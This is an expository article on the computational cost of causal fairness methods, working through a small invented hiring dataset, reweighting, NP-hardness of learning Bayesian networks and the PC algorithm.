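# The computational cost of causal fairness methods

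## Fairness definitions, causal graphs and computational cost

Causal fairness methods are techniques for testing whether a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, causes a decision about a person, and for removing that influence from the data or from the model that makes the decision. They are part of algorithmic fairness, the study of fairness in automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and policing. Much work in that field compares statistics between groups, such as the shares of male and female applicants whom a bank approves for a loan. Causal methods add a model of how the data was generated, usually a graph with arrows between attributes. Obtaining and using this model takes computation, sometimes a great deal.

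The standard example used to justify the extra effort is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44.3% of its male applicants and 34.6% of its female applicants. But women had applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates, as Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues recount in *Capuchin* (2019), and a breakdown by department showed a slight advantage for women. Whether the university discriminated depends on how gender affected admission, and on whether an effect through choice of department is acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim argue in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish between the different ways gender can affect admission, even with unlimited data.

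### A small hiring dataset

An invented dataset of 800 job applicants illustrates the definitions. Gender is the sensitive attribute (S). Department is an admissible attribute (A), so it may influence the decision even if gender affects department. Marital status is inadmissible (I), so it must not influence the decision, partly because it can stand in for gender. The label (Y), which a classifier learns to predict, records whether the firm hired the applicant.

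| Gender | Department | Marital status | Applicants | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Engineering | Married | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Man | Engineering | Unmarried | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Man | Sales | Married | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Man | Sales | Unmarried | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Woman | Engineering | Married | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Woman | Engineering | Unmarried | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Woman | Sales | Married | 120 | 36 | 30% |
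| Woman | Sales | Unmarried | 180 | 18 | 10% |

Salimi and colleagues had already assigned these roles in Adult, a widely used income dataset with about 48,000 rows. They treated gender as sensitive, marital status as inadmissible, and occupation, education and working hours as admissible.

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. The hiring graph has four arrows: gender → department, gender → marital status, department → hired, and marital status → hired. No arrow goes directly from gender to hired, since men and women with the same department and marital status have the same hiring rate. If a recruiter reacted to a woman's name on a résumé, the graph would need that arrow.

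Structural equations go further than the graph. They give each variable's value as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved term U:

department = f₁(gender, U₁)
marital status = f₂(gender, U₂)
hired = f₃(department, marital status, U₃)

### Demographic parity

Suppose a classifier hires applicants at exactly the rates in the table, and write Ŷ for its decision. Demographic parity, the simplest statistical definition of fairness, requires equal rates for the two groups:

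P(Ŷ = 1 | S = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = woman)

The classifier hires 37% of the men and 23% of the women, so it misses parity by 14 percentage points. Computing this gap takes one pass over the rows and a few counters. However, the gap includes a part that comes from men applying more often to engineering, which the firm may regard as legitimate. Parity can also hold where it should not, as in a college that Salimi and colleagues construct. One department admits 80% of men and 20% of women, the other does the reverse, and the college as a whole admits 32% of each.

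### Intervention and the three causal definitions

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets an attribute to a value from outside. It replaces the structural equation for X with the constant x, which deletes every arrow into X in the graph. This differs from observing the people who already have X = x. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) illustrates how large the difference can be with a hypothetical cohort, half of it men, in which 99% of men and 1% of women have a prior conviction. The employer hires 6% of convicted men, 1% of convicted women, 20% of unconvicted men and 5% of unconvicted women. Overall, 5.95% of convicted applicants get the job against 5.15% of the others, so convictions appear not to hurt an applicant's chances. But nearly all the convicted applicants are men, whom this employer prefers. If an experimenter could assign convictions at random, each group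 would be half men, and the hiring rates would be 3.5% for convicted applicants and 12.5% for the others.

Gender has no causes in the hiring graph, so setting it and observing it give the same probabilities. Department has a cause, and setting it gives a slightly different hiring rate from observing it. The observed rate in engineering is 41%, and the rate under do(department = engineering) is 40%.

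**Justifiable fairness**, which Salimi and colleagues introduced, allows the sensitive attribute to affect decisions only through admissible attributes. Let K be any set of attributes that contains all the admissible ones but neither S nor the decision. For every such K, every assignment k of values to it and every decision y,

P(Ŷ = y | do(S = man), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(S = woman), do(K = k))

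In the example, K is either {department} or {department, marital status}. Fixing both attributes leaves no gap between the hiring rates of men and women. If only department is fixed, at engineering, marital status still depends on gender and the classifier hires 42% of men and 38% of women, so it does not meet the fairness definition for K = {department}.

The number of sets K doubles with each inadmissible attribute, so twenty such attributes give 1,048,576 sets to check. A causal graph makes this enumeration unnecessary. Salimi and colleagues prove that an algorithm is justifiably fair if every directed path from the sensitive attribute to the decision passes through an admissible attribute, and one quick search of the graph can test this.

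**Counterfactual fairness** concerns a particular person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that for anyone with sensitive attribute s and other attributes x, and for every alternative value s′,

P(Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s)

where Ŷ(S←s′) is the decision that the structural equations produce after someone replaces the equation for S with s′. The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: infer the person's unobserved terms from the record (abduction), change the sensitive attribute (action), and run the equations forward (prediction).

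The classifier gives a married woman who applied to sales a 30% chance of being hired. Suppose U₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and women choose engineering when it exceeds 0.75, while men do so when it exceeds 0.25. Since she applied to sales, her U₁ is at most 0.75, so had she been a man, she would have chosen engineering with probability 2/3. If marital status works in a similar way, with a threshold of 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, she would still be married. Her chance of being hired would then be 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 30%, or about 43%, rather than 30%, so the classifier is not counterfactually fair.

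The data don't support that 43%, however. If men instead chose engineering when U₁ is *below* 0.75, the table and the result of any experiment would stay the same, but every woman in sales would have chosen engineering had she been a man, and her chance would be 50%. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are usually impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable.

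A common paraphrase of counterfactual fairness ignores the attributes that change along with gender. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes a loan decision that stays the same if the applicant's race or gender changes and all other attributes are held constant. By that test, the hiring classifier passes, because the woman's chance stays at 30% when department and marital status are held constant. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the sensitive attribute does not influence. They prove that any predictor built solely from such attributes is counterfactually fair, but the hiring data contain none, since gender affects both department and marital status. They had the same problem with law-school records, where they judged that race and sex influenced both test scores and grades.

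**Limits on path-specific effects** separate the routes. A path-specific effect is the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen paths. In the notation of *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), ρ is the set of impermissible paths, and Ŷ(s, s′; ρ) is the decision when variables respond to s along those paths and to s′ along all others. Nabi and Shpitser bound the resulting effect from below and above:

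ε₁ ≤ E[Ŷ(s, s′; ρ)] − E[Ŷ(s′)] ≤ ε₂

Here E is the average over applicants. Let s be man, s′ be woman, and ρ be the single path gender → marital status → hired. If women kept their own departments but had the marital statuses of men, the classifier would hire 27% of them instead of 23%, so the effect along the forbidden path is 4 percentage points. The same calculation for department gives 10 points, and in this example the two effects add up to the whole gap of 14. The classifier would pass with a tolerance of 5 points but fail with a tolerance of zero.

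Nabi and Shpitser find support for this view in employment law. A US appeals court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. They interpret this as a direct effect, with the applicant's qualifications held fixed. In their view, which paths count as discriminatory depends on the domain. For example, a fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting.

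*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that path-specific fairness coincides with counterfactual fairness when ρ contains every path and the comparison conditions on all of a person's attributes. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies the distinction between fair and unfair paths to individual decisions, and describes computing the path-specific effect as often intractable.

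### Whether the cheaper definition would do

*A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* places fairness definitions on Pearl's three rungs (correlation, intervention and counterfactuals). Demographic parity is on the lowest rung, justifiable fairness on the middle one, and counterfactual fairness on the highest. Definitions on higher rungs need stronger assumptions and usually more work, so it matters whether they have any benefit over those on lower rungs.

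Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds very little to demographic parity, because any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple benchmarks beat three causal algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

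Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that any predictor satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually unfair under some causal model that fits the data. For example, a firm hires applicants whose score is heads, where heads and tails are equally likely. In one causal model, gender has no effect on the score. In another, each applicant would have had the opposite score if their gender had been different. Both models generate the same data, and the firm's rule satisfies parity in both, but it is counterfactually fair only in the first.

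Silva seems right about the equivalence. Rosenblatt's step from counterfactual fairness to parity holds in graphs like the hiring one, where gender has no causes, but the step from parity back to counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that cannot be derived from the data. Researchers disagree about whether to rely on such a model. Salimi and colleagues prefer interventions because they can be tested with data. Kusner and colleagues object that a constraint on averages would permit strong discrimination against half the population if the other half were favoured equally strongly.

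### Conditional independence, equivalence classes and faithfulness

Causal graphs connect to data mainly through conditional independence. X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, X tells nothing more about Y:

P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z)

In the hiring data, being hired is independent of gender given department and marital status. One can read this off the graph using a rule called d-separation, which *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) explains with three patterns. In a chain (X → Z → Y) and in a fork (X ← Z → Y), X and Y are associated until one conditions on Z. In a collider (X → Z ← Y), they are independent until one conditions on Z.

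Conditional independence can also be used to test fairness without a graph. Salimi and colleagues prove that if the label in the training data is independent of the sensitive and inadmissible attributes given the admissible ones, then any classifier whose predictions closely track the label is justifiably fair. The hiring data fail this test because, within engineering, the firm hired 50% of married applicants and 30% of unmarried ones.

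Chains and forks imply the same independences, so data alone often cannot distinguish between several graphs. A set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences is called an equivalence class. For the hiring data, the class has three members. All three have arrows from department and marital status into hired, because hired is a collider between them. The other two arrows can form the fork department ← gender → marital status, the chain department → gender → marital status, or the chain marital status → gender → department. A person can rule out both chains, because neither the department someone applies to nor their marital status changes their gender, but a computer has to be given that fact. The choice of graph matters for the fairness verdict, because gender cannot influence hiring through department in a graph with department → gender. For less familiar attributes, there may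 be no such obvious fact to rule graphs out.

Inferring a graph from data usually also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph. This assumption fails when effects cancel. If the firm's hiring rate had been 8 points higher in sales than in engineering, and 8 points higher for married applicants than for unmarried ones, women would have gained 4 points through department and lost 4 through marital status. Gender and hiring would then look independent even though two causal paths connect them. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, note that d-separation guarantees certain independences in the data, but that faithfulness is needed to exclude additional ones.

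### What drives the cost

The running time of these methods depends mostly on the number of rows n, the number of attributes d, the number of values each attribute can take, and the density of the graph, meaning how many arrows it has for its size.

The number of rows usually matters least of the four, because many steps only count the rows. A joint table has one cell for each combination of attribute values, so the four two-valued hiring attributes need 2⁴ = 16 cells, while twenty attributes with 10 values each need 10²⁰. A machine that visited a billion cells per second would take more than 3,000 years to visit them all. Practical programs don't build such a table. It would also be almost empty, because a dataset of 48,000 rows fills at most 48,000 cells. There would nearly always be no data for estimating a probability conditional on all the other attributes.

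A sparse graph avoids much of this by splitting the joint distribution into small factors. For the hiring data:

P(gender, department, marital status, hired) = P(gender) · P(department | gender) · P(marital status | gender) · P(hired | department, marital status)

If each of the 20 attributes has at most two direct causes, each factor needs at most 10³ entries, so the full set needs at most 20,000 numbers instead of 10²⁰. With up to five direct causes each, the maximum rises to 20 million. Denser graphs also tend to have more directed paths. The example has two from gender to hired, while a graph of 20 attributes in which each points to all later ones has 262,144 from the first attribute to the last.

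Computer scientists distinguish polynomial growth, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, from exponential growth, where the input size appears in the exponent.

| Attributes d | d³ | 2ᵈ | 10ᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | 10²⁰ |
| 40 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion | 10⁴⁰ |

With ten attributes, d³ and 2ᵈ are nearly equal, so an exponential method can be usable on a narrow table but impractical on a wide one. Polynomial methods can also be slow. On 48,000 rows, a method that takes n³ steps needs about 10¹⁴ of them, which would take about 30 hours at a billion steps per second.

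### NP-hardness

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list much faster than trying every group of 300. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of it unless P equals NP.

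Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime. A related question had been settled ten days earlier, when, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had regarded this algebraic analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a certain function of a matrix, and proving it does not settle whether P equals NP. NP-hardness results in fairness therefore keep their usual condition, "unless P equals NP".

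NP-hardness results also concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a method that is fast on every input. A particular dataset may still be quick to process, because the difficult inputs may not resemble a personnel file, or because the file may have so few attributes that even exhaustive search finishes quickly. Fortnow makes the same point more generally, noting that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. For someone choosing a method, an NP-hardness proof is a reason to measure running times on realistic data before making promises about them.

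### Where the cost arises

A causal fairness project can require computation at three stages. The first is obtaining the causal graph. Experts can draw it, or an algorithm can infer it from data, which is called causal discovery and is NP-hard in general. The second is using the graph and a dataset to calculate effects, such as probabilities under intervention, counterfactuals for individuals, or effects along chosen paths. The third is enforcing a constraint by changing the training data or the classifier until the chosen fairness definition holds. Salimi and colleagues prove that repairing a dataset to satisfy even a single conditional independence is NP-hard.

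Few projects need the full computation at all three stages. The independence test for justifiable fairness requires a list of admissible attributes but no graph. Limiting path-specific effects requires a graph, an estimate of the effects and a way to keep them within bounds. Statistical reweighting, which gives training rows different weights so that the weighted data meet a fairness condition, can work from counts without a graph or estimates of causal effects.

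## Reweighting as the cheap baseline

Reweighting is the obvious method to run first because it has no settings to tune and finishes almost at once. It changes how much each row counts without changing any recorded labels. The standard version, called "reweighing", comes from Kamiran and Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the three most widely adopted methods for reducing bias.

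### Weights from four counts

A row with sensitive attribute s and label y gets the weight

w(s, y) = P(s) · P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is the share of such rows expected if S and Y were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. Combinations rarer than expected get a weight above 1.

Suppose a firm hired 300 of 500 male applicants and 100 of 500 female applicants. Half the applicants are men and the firm hired 40% overall, so if hiring were independent of sex, hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of applicants. They actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3.

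| Group | Rows | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 300 | 20% | 30% | 2/3 | 200 |
| Rejected men | 200 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 300 |
| Hired women | 100 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 200 |
| Rejected women | 400 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 300 |

In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 40% for both men and women. This works for any table in which every combination of s and y occurs, because multiplying P(s, y) by its weight cancels the denominator and leaves P(s) · P(y), so s and y are independent. The overall hiring rate and the shares of men and women do not change.

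A program fills four counters in one pass over the rows, then computes four weights and looks up the right one for each row. The running time grows in proportion to the number of rows n and does not depend on the number of other attributes, because the program never reads them.

Kamiran and Calders also describe a method called massaging, which changes labels instead of weights. In this example, it would relabel 100 hired men as rejected and 100 rejected women as hired. Choosing them requires first training a classifier to rank the candidates, a training run that reweighting doesn't need.

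*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, points out that the learning algorithm must be able to use the weights. For algorithms that can't, Kamiran and Calders draw rows at random, with replacement, until the four groups reach their target sizes of 200, 300, 200 and 300.

### When every weight is 1

The formula uses only S and Y, so it misses discrimination that cancels out in the totals. The college that Salimi and colleagues constructed, which they call College I, is an example. Its admission rates are consistent with 100 male and 100 female applicants who apply as follows:

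| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Department B | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Whole college | 100 | 32 (32%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

The weight for admitted men is 0.5 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 1, and the other three weights are also 1. Reweighting therefore leaves the data unchanged, and a classifier trained on this data can learn to favour men in one department and women in the other. Deleting the gender column may not help, since in this story both departments select on hobbies, which can stand in for gender.

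Computing the weights separately within each department would expose the problem here, but comparisons within departments can also mislead. In College II, the companion example, both departments admit people solely on qualifications, and half of each sex is qualified. Yet department A admits 80% of women and 100% of men, and department B admits 20% of women and 44% of men. These gaps appear because gender and qualifications both affect where people apply, which makes department a collider. Salimi and colleagues count College II as justifiably fair because gender affects admission only through the choice of department. The college admits half of each sex, so every weight is again 1. The method therefore treats a discriminating college and a fair one identically, and telling them apart requires some causal knowledge.

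### Predictions after training

Even where the weights change the data, they make the *labels* independent of the sensitive attribute, but not necessarily a classifier's predictions. In the dataset of 800 applicants, the firm hired 37% of men and 23% of women. Reweighting brings both groups to a hiring rate of 30%, with weights of 0.81 for hired men, 1.11 for rejected men, 1.30 for hired women and 0.91 for rejected women.

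Suppose a classifier learns the weighted hiring rate for each combination of department and marital status, without access to gender. Applied to the same 800 people, it selects 35% of the men and 24% of the women. An 11-point gap remains, down from 14, because men still apply mostly to engineering and the classifier still selects engineering applicants at a higher rate. It also selects 46% of married engineering applicants and 29% of unmarried ones, so its decisions still depend on marital status, which the firm ruled out as an influence.

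Giving the classifier access to gender nearly closes the gap, so that it hires about 30% of men and 29% of women. But reweighting multiplies each person's odds of being hired by w(s, hired) / w(s, rejected), which is 1.43 for women and 0.73 for men, whatever their other attributes. This creates a gender gap between otherwise identical applicants. The firm had hired 50% of married engineering applicants of each gender, but the classifier hires 59% of the women and 42% of the men. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid this outcome. They assume that a classifier should ideally not use the sensitive attribute to make predictions, partly because an organisation may have to answer legally for "reverse discrimination".

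Their experiments confirm that dropping the sensitive attribute does not reliably reduce the parity gap. On the Adult dataset, a decision tree had a gap of 16.5 points when trained with sex and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, dropping sex cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9. Reweighting did better than dropping the attribute and kept accuracy high, but it did less well than massaging or a sampling method that duplicates and removes borderline cases.

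Any method of reaching parity can also reduce accuracy, measured against the recorded labels. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a perfectly accurate classifier must keep its overall hiring rate, removing each point of the parity gap lowers accuracy by at least 2 · P(man) · P(woman) points. With 500 men and 500 women, closing a 40-point gap lowers accuracy by at least 20 points. If the labels record past discrimination, this drop may not mean that the classifier's decisions are worse.

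Recent evaluations are mildly favourable. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues found in simulations that reweighting roughly halved the parity gap in predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 points in one setting and from 3.8 to 1.7 in another. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighting ranked second on fairness in 9 of 16 cases for classifiers trained on a fixed dataset, but the improvement was small and predictive performance fell. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested three ways of altering training data on synthetic records generated with privacy protection, and reweighting gave the most stable and predictable gains. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) gives some theoretical support for this stability by proving that the weighted training loss stays within fixed bounds of the loss on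 the original data, even when a group becomes severely under-represented.

### Error rates

People often use reweighting to equalise error rates, such as the share of true cases that a medical classifier misses in each group. The formula for the weights doesn't include errors, and Ionescu and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They simulated datasets of 10,000 people, repeating each setting 3,000 times, and trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights. The rate of a condition was 10% in one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in the other.

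The worst case was a minority group that made up 20% of the population and had the higher rate, 13.5%. A logistic regression missed 30.7% of this group's cases before reweighting and 36.8% after, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in miss rates between the two groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought reweighting had worked.

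This pattern arises because reweighting multiplies each group's predicted odds by a factor that moves its predicted risk towards the rate in the whole population, which is close to the majority's own rate. In these simulations, the odds fell by about 23% for a higher-risk minority but by only 7% for a higher-risk majority. Miss rates in the higher-risk minority rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six classifiers. For the decision tree, the groups' miss rates differed by only 0.3 points before reweighting and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards.

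These simulations assume correct labels. Ionescu and colleagues note that if doctors screen a minority group less often for postpartum depression, the group's recorded rate will be too low, and raising its predicted risk may correct that error. Someone deciding whether to reweight therefore has to judge how the labels were produced, and can't tell that from the counts.

Chen and colleagues found a similar transfer between groups on real data. They tested eight bias mitigation methods, including reweighting, on 44 tasks built from five datasets. They measured the true positive rate, which in a hiring system would be the share of suitable applicants whom the classifier accepts. Depending on the method, this rate rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%.

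### Several sensitive attributes

Kamiran and Calders consider only one sensitive attribute with two values. The formula is easy to extend, and AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, accepts a list of attributes and weights each combination of group and label. This still takes little computation, since five two-valued attributes and a two-valued label need 64 counters instead of four, all filled in one pass over the data.

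The trouble is that some of these counts are very small. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), an evaluation of death predictions for hospital patients, split the patients into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had between 9 and 817 patients, and half of them had five deaths or fewer. In a hospital where 10% of patients die, a group of 100 patients would have ten deaths if death were independent of group. If the group has only one recorded death, the patient who died gets a weight of 10. A second death would halve that weight to 5. If nobody in the group died, the formula divides by zero, and there is no row to give more weight to.

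Ionescu and colleagues did not simulate such combined groups, but they expect small groups and extreme weights to increase the harms. Merging groups or capping the weights would make the numbers more stable, but independence would no longer be exact.

### More expensive weights

Other ways of choosing weights can take far more computation than this formula. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends the method to numerical labels, where there are no cells to count, so it has to estimate probability densities instead. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) trains a model, adjusts the weights according to how much the model relies on sensitive features, and repeats. FairWASP, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), looks for whole-number weights that satisfy demographic parity while keeping the data as close as possible to the original.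 It formulates this as a mixed-integer program, a class of optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general.

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) presents FairShap, which weights each training row by how much it contributes to fairness. It measures this contribution with the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in a fairness score when the row joins each possible subset of the other rows. Computing this directly is infeasible because the paper's 34,189 training rows from Adult have more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

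FairShap avoids the enumeration with a formula that is exact for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a person according to the most similar training rows. For each row in a separate reference set, the program sorts the training rows by distance and then processes them in a single pass. The Adult dataset, with 7,326 reference rows, took 12.7 seconds on a laptop processor. Larger datasets with 18 attributes took 14.7 seconds for 60,000 rows, 29.1 seconds for 80,000 and 47.8 seconds for 100,000. The time more than tripled between 60,000 and 100,000 rows because the training and reference sets both grew, and the program compares every row in one with every row in the other.

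These times are tolerable, but it isn't clear that the extra computation is worthwhile on large datasets. On Adult, the Kamiran–Calders weights reduced the difference between men's and women's true positive rates from 45 points to 0.2, and FairShap did about equally well. On the German Credit data, with only 1,000 rows, the simple weights reduced the difference from 10.7 points to 6.2, while the better FairShap variant reached 0.2. FairShap takes about a millisecond on a dataset that size. So in these two cases, FairShap clearly improved on the simple weights only on the smaller dataset, where it also ran faster. A rival approach that estimates each row's influence from a trained model is slower. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver calculate that tuning it on 60,000 rows would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

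Neural causal reweighting targets causal definitions of fairness directly. The method in *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) needs a causal graph, which someone must supply. One neural network follows the structure of the graph, with a small sub-network for each attribute that has causes. A second network shares these sub-networks but sets the sensitive attribute by intervention. A third, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the predicted outcomes which value the intervention set. Training alternates between updating the networks and updating the weights, giving more weight to rows whose predicted outcome changes little under the intervention. The weights must be non-negative, average 1 and not differ too much from 1, so each weight update requires solving an optimisation problem with one unknown per row.

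Zhao and colleagues trained for 30 passes over the data on an ordinary desktop processor and give no running times. On Adult, the total effect of sex on income fell from 0.185 to 0.002, while a decision tree's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.2%. They calculated the effects with a discriminator like the one used to set the weights, which weakens this evidence. If nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, the total effect is also the same as the parity gap, which weights computed from four counts can remove from the training labels. The extra computation makes more sense for effects along chosen paths and for counterfactual fairness, which the method also covers and the simple formula cannot express.

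The learned weights are worth checking before use. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the people in the Adult dataset by weight, older people from Europe or Asia tended to rank highest and younger Black people from Caribbean countries lowest. A classifier trained with those weights to remove an effect of sex would learn least from the people ranked lowest.

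## Learning the causal graph from data

Counterfactual fairness and limits on path-specific effects both need a causal graph, and most datasets come without one. Experts or a language model can propose a graph, or an algorithm can try to infer it from the data. A method that needs the whole graph may be impractical, because the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of attributes. The four hiring attributes allow 543 directed graphs without cycles. Ten attributes allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 130 years to score at a billion graphs per second.

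A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A program can sort a list of names without trying every possible order, and causal discovery algorithms are similarly designed to avoid checking every possible graph. How much computation they can save depends on the assumptions made about the data and on what counts as a correct answer.

### The NP-hardness theorem

The best-known negative result is in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2003). A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). The size of a network is the number of probabilities one has to specify. The hiring graph needs nine (one for gender, two each for department and marital status, and four for hired),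 whereas a single table of all 16 combinations of values would need 15.

The theorem concerns a yes-or-no question called LEARN. Given a set of variables, a probability distribution over them and a bound B, is there a network with at most B parameters that can represent the distribution exactly? For the hiring data and B = 9, the answer is yes. With enough data, almost all scoring rules in practical use give the best score to the smallest network that represents the distribution. An algorithm that always found the best-scoring network could therefore answer LEARN by checking whether that network has at most B parameters.

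Chickering and colleagues prove that LEARN is NP-hard by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be hard into LEARN. They start from the feedback arc set problem, which is to decide whether removing at most k arrows from a directed graph can break all its cycles. This problem is NP-hard even if no node touches more than three arrows.

In the translation, each node becomes a variable with nine possible values. Each arrow, say from V to W, becomes a small group of seven observed variables and one hidden variable. The hidden variable influences two of the observed ones, C and F. Since nobody observes it, C and F stay dependent whatever else one conditions on, so any network over the observed variables needs an arrow between them. There are two economical ways to add one:

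- An arrow from C to F, which takes 16 parameters for the pair and creates a directed path from V to W.
- An arrow from F to C, which takes 18 parameters and creates no such path.

If every group on a cycle used the 16-parameter version, the network would also contain a cycle, which the definition forbids. At least one group on each cycle therefore has to use the 18-parameter version. In the smallest network, as few groups as possible use it, and the arrows corresponding to those groups form the smallest set whose removal breaks every cycle. For three nodes in a ring, the formula in the proof gives 654 parameters if all three groups use the 16-parameter version and 656 if one doesn't. A network with at most 656 parameters therefore exists exactly when removing one arrow breaks the ring.

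Learning the graph remains hard even when the algorithm has an "independence oracle", which instantly and correctly answers any question about conditional independence. Chickering and colleagues prove this using distributions from a known network with hidden variables, for which an ordinary program can answer the same questions in polynomial time using d-separation. A fast learning algorithm that relied on the oracle could therefore use this program instead and solve the feedback arc set problem quickly.

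The problem is also hard when each variable is limited to three parents, because the networks in the proof never use more than three. Chickering and colleagues left the case of two parents open, though they expected it to be hard as well. Bhattacharyya, Choo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets* that finding a small network remains NP-hard even when one is guaranteed to exist.

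The hidden variables are essential to the proof. Chickering and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of independence tests is enough if some graph over the observed variables accounts for every dependence and independence among them, and if there is a known limit on the number of parents. They doubt that these assumptions hold in most real applications. These assumptions seem likely to fail for fairness data. For example, family wealth may affect both education and income, but personnel files rarely record it.

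### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm makes those assumptions and doesn't look for the smallest network directly. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced it in 1991, and it is still the standard example of a constraint-based method, meaning one that infers the graph from conditional independence tests. It assumes faithfulness, and it assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded attributes. It works as follows:

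1. Connect every pair of attributes with an undirected edge.
2. Test each pair for independence without conditioning on anything, and delete the edge if the pair is independent.
3. Test the remaining pairs again, conditioning on one neighbouring attribute at a time, then on two, and so on. When a set of attributes makes a pair independent, delete the edge and store the set.
4. Stop when no attribute has enough neighbours left to form a larger set.
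5. Look for triples X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. If Z is not in the set stored for X and Y, it must be a collider, so point both edges into Z.
6. Orient any other edge whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

With perfect tests, the algorithm gets the right result on the hiring data. It starts with six edges, and step 2 deletes none of them because every pair is associated. It then deletes the edge between department and marital status, which are independent given gender because 60% of men and 40% of women are married in each department. It also deletes the edge between gender and hired, which are independent given department and marital status. Step 5 directs the edges from department and marital status into hired, because hired is not in the set stored for that pair. The two edges at gender stay undirected, which leaves the equivalence class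 of three graphs described earlier.

Real tests can give wrong results even on data this tidy. Within engineering, the firm hired 42% of men and 38% of women, and within sales 22% and 18%. A chi-squared test on 800 rows gives a p-value of about 0.53 for these differences, so PC would treat gender and hired as independent given department alone. It would correctly delete the edge between them but store the wrong separating set. Because that set omits marital status, step 5 would treat marital status as a collider and draw an arrow to it from hired, which contradicts the arrow needed in the other direction. With the same percentages, the test would need about 3,800 rows to reach significance at the 5% level. Specifying that hiring happens last would rule out the arrow from hired to marital status.

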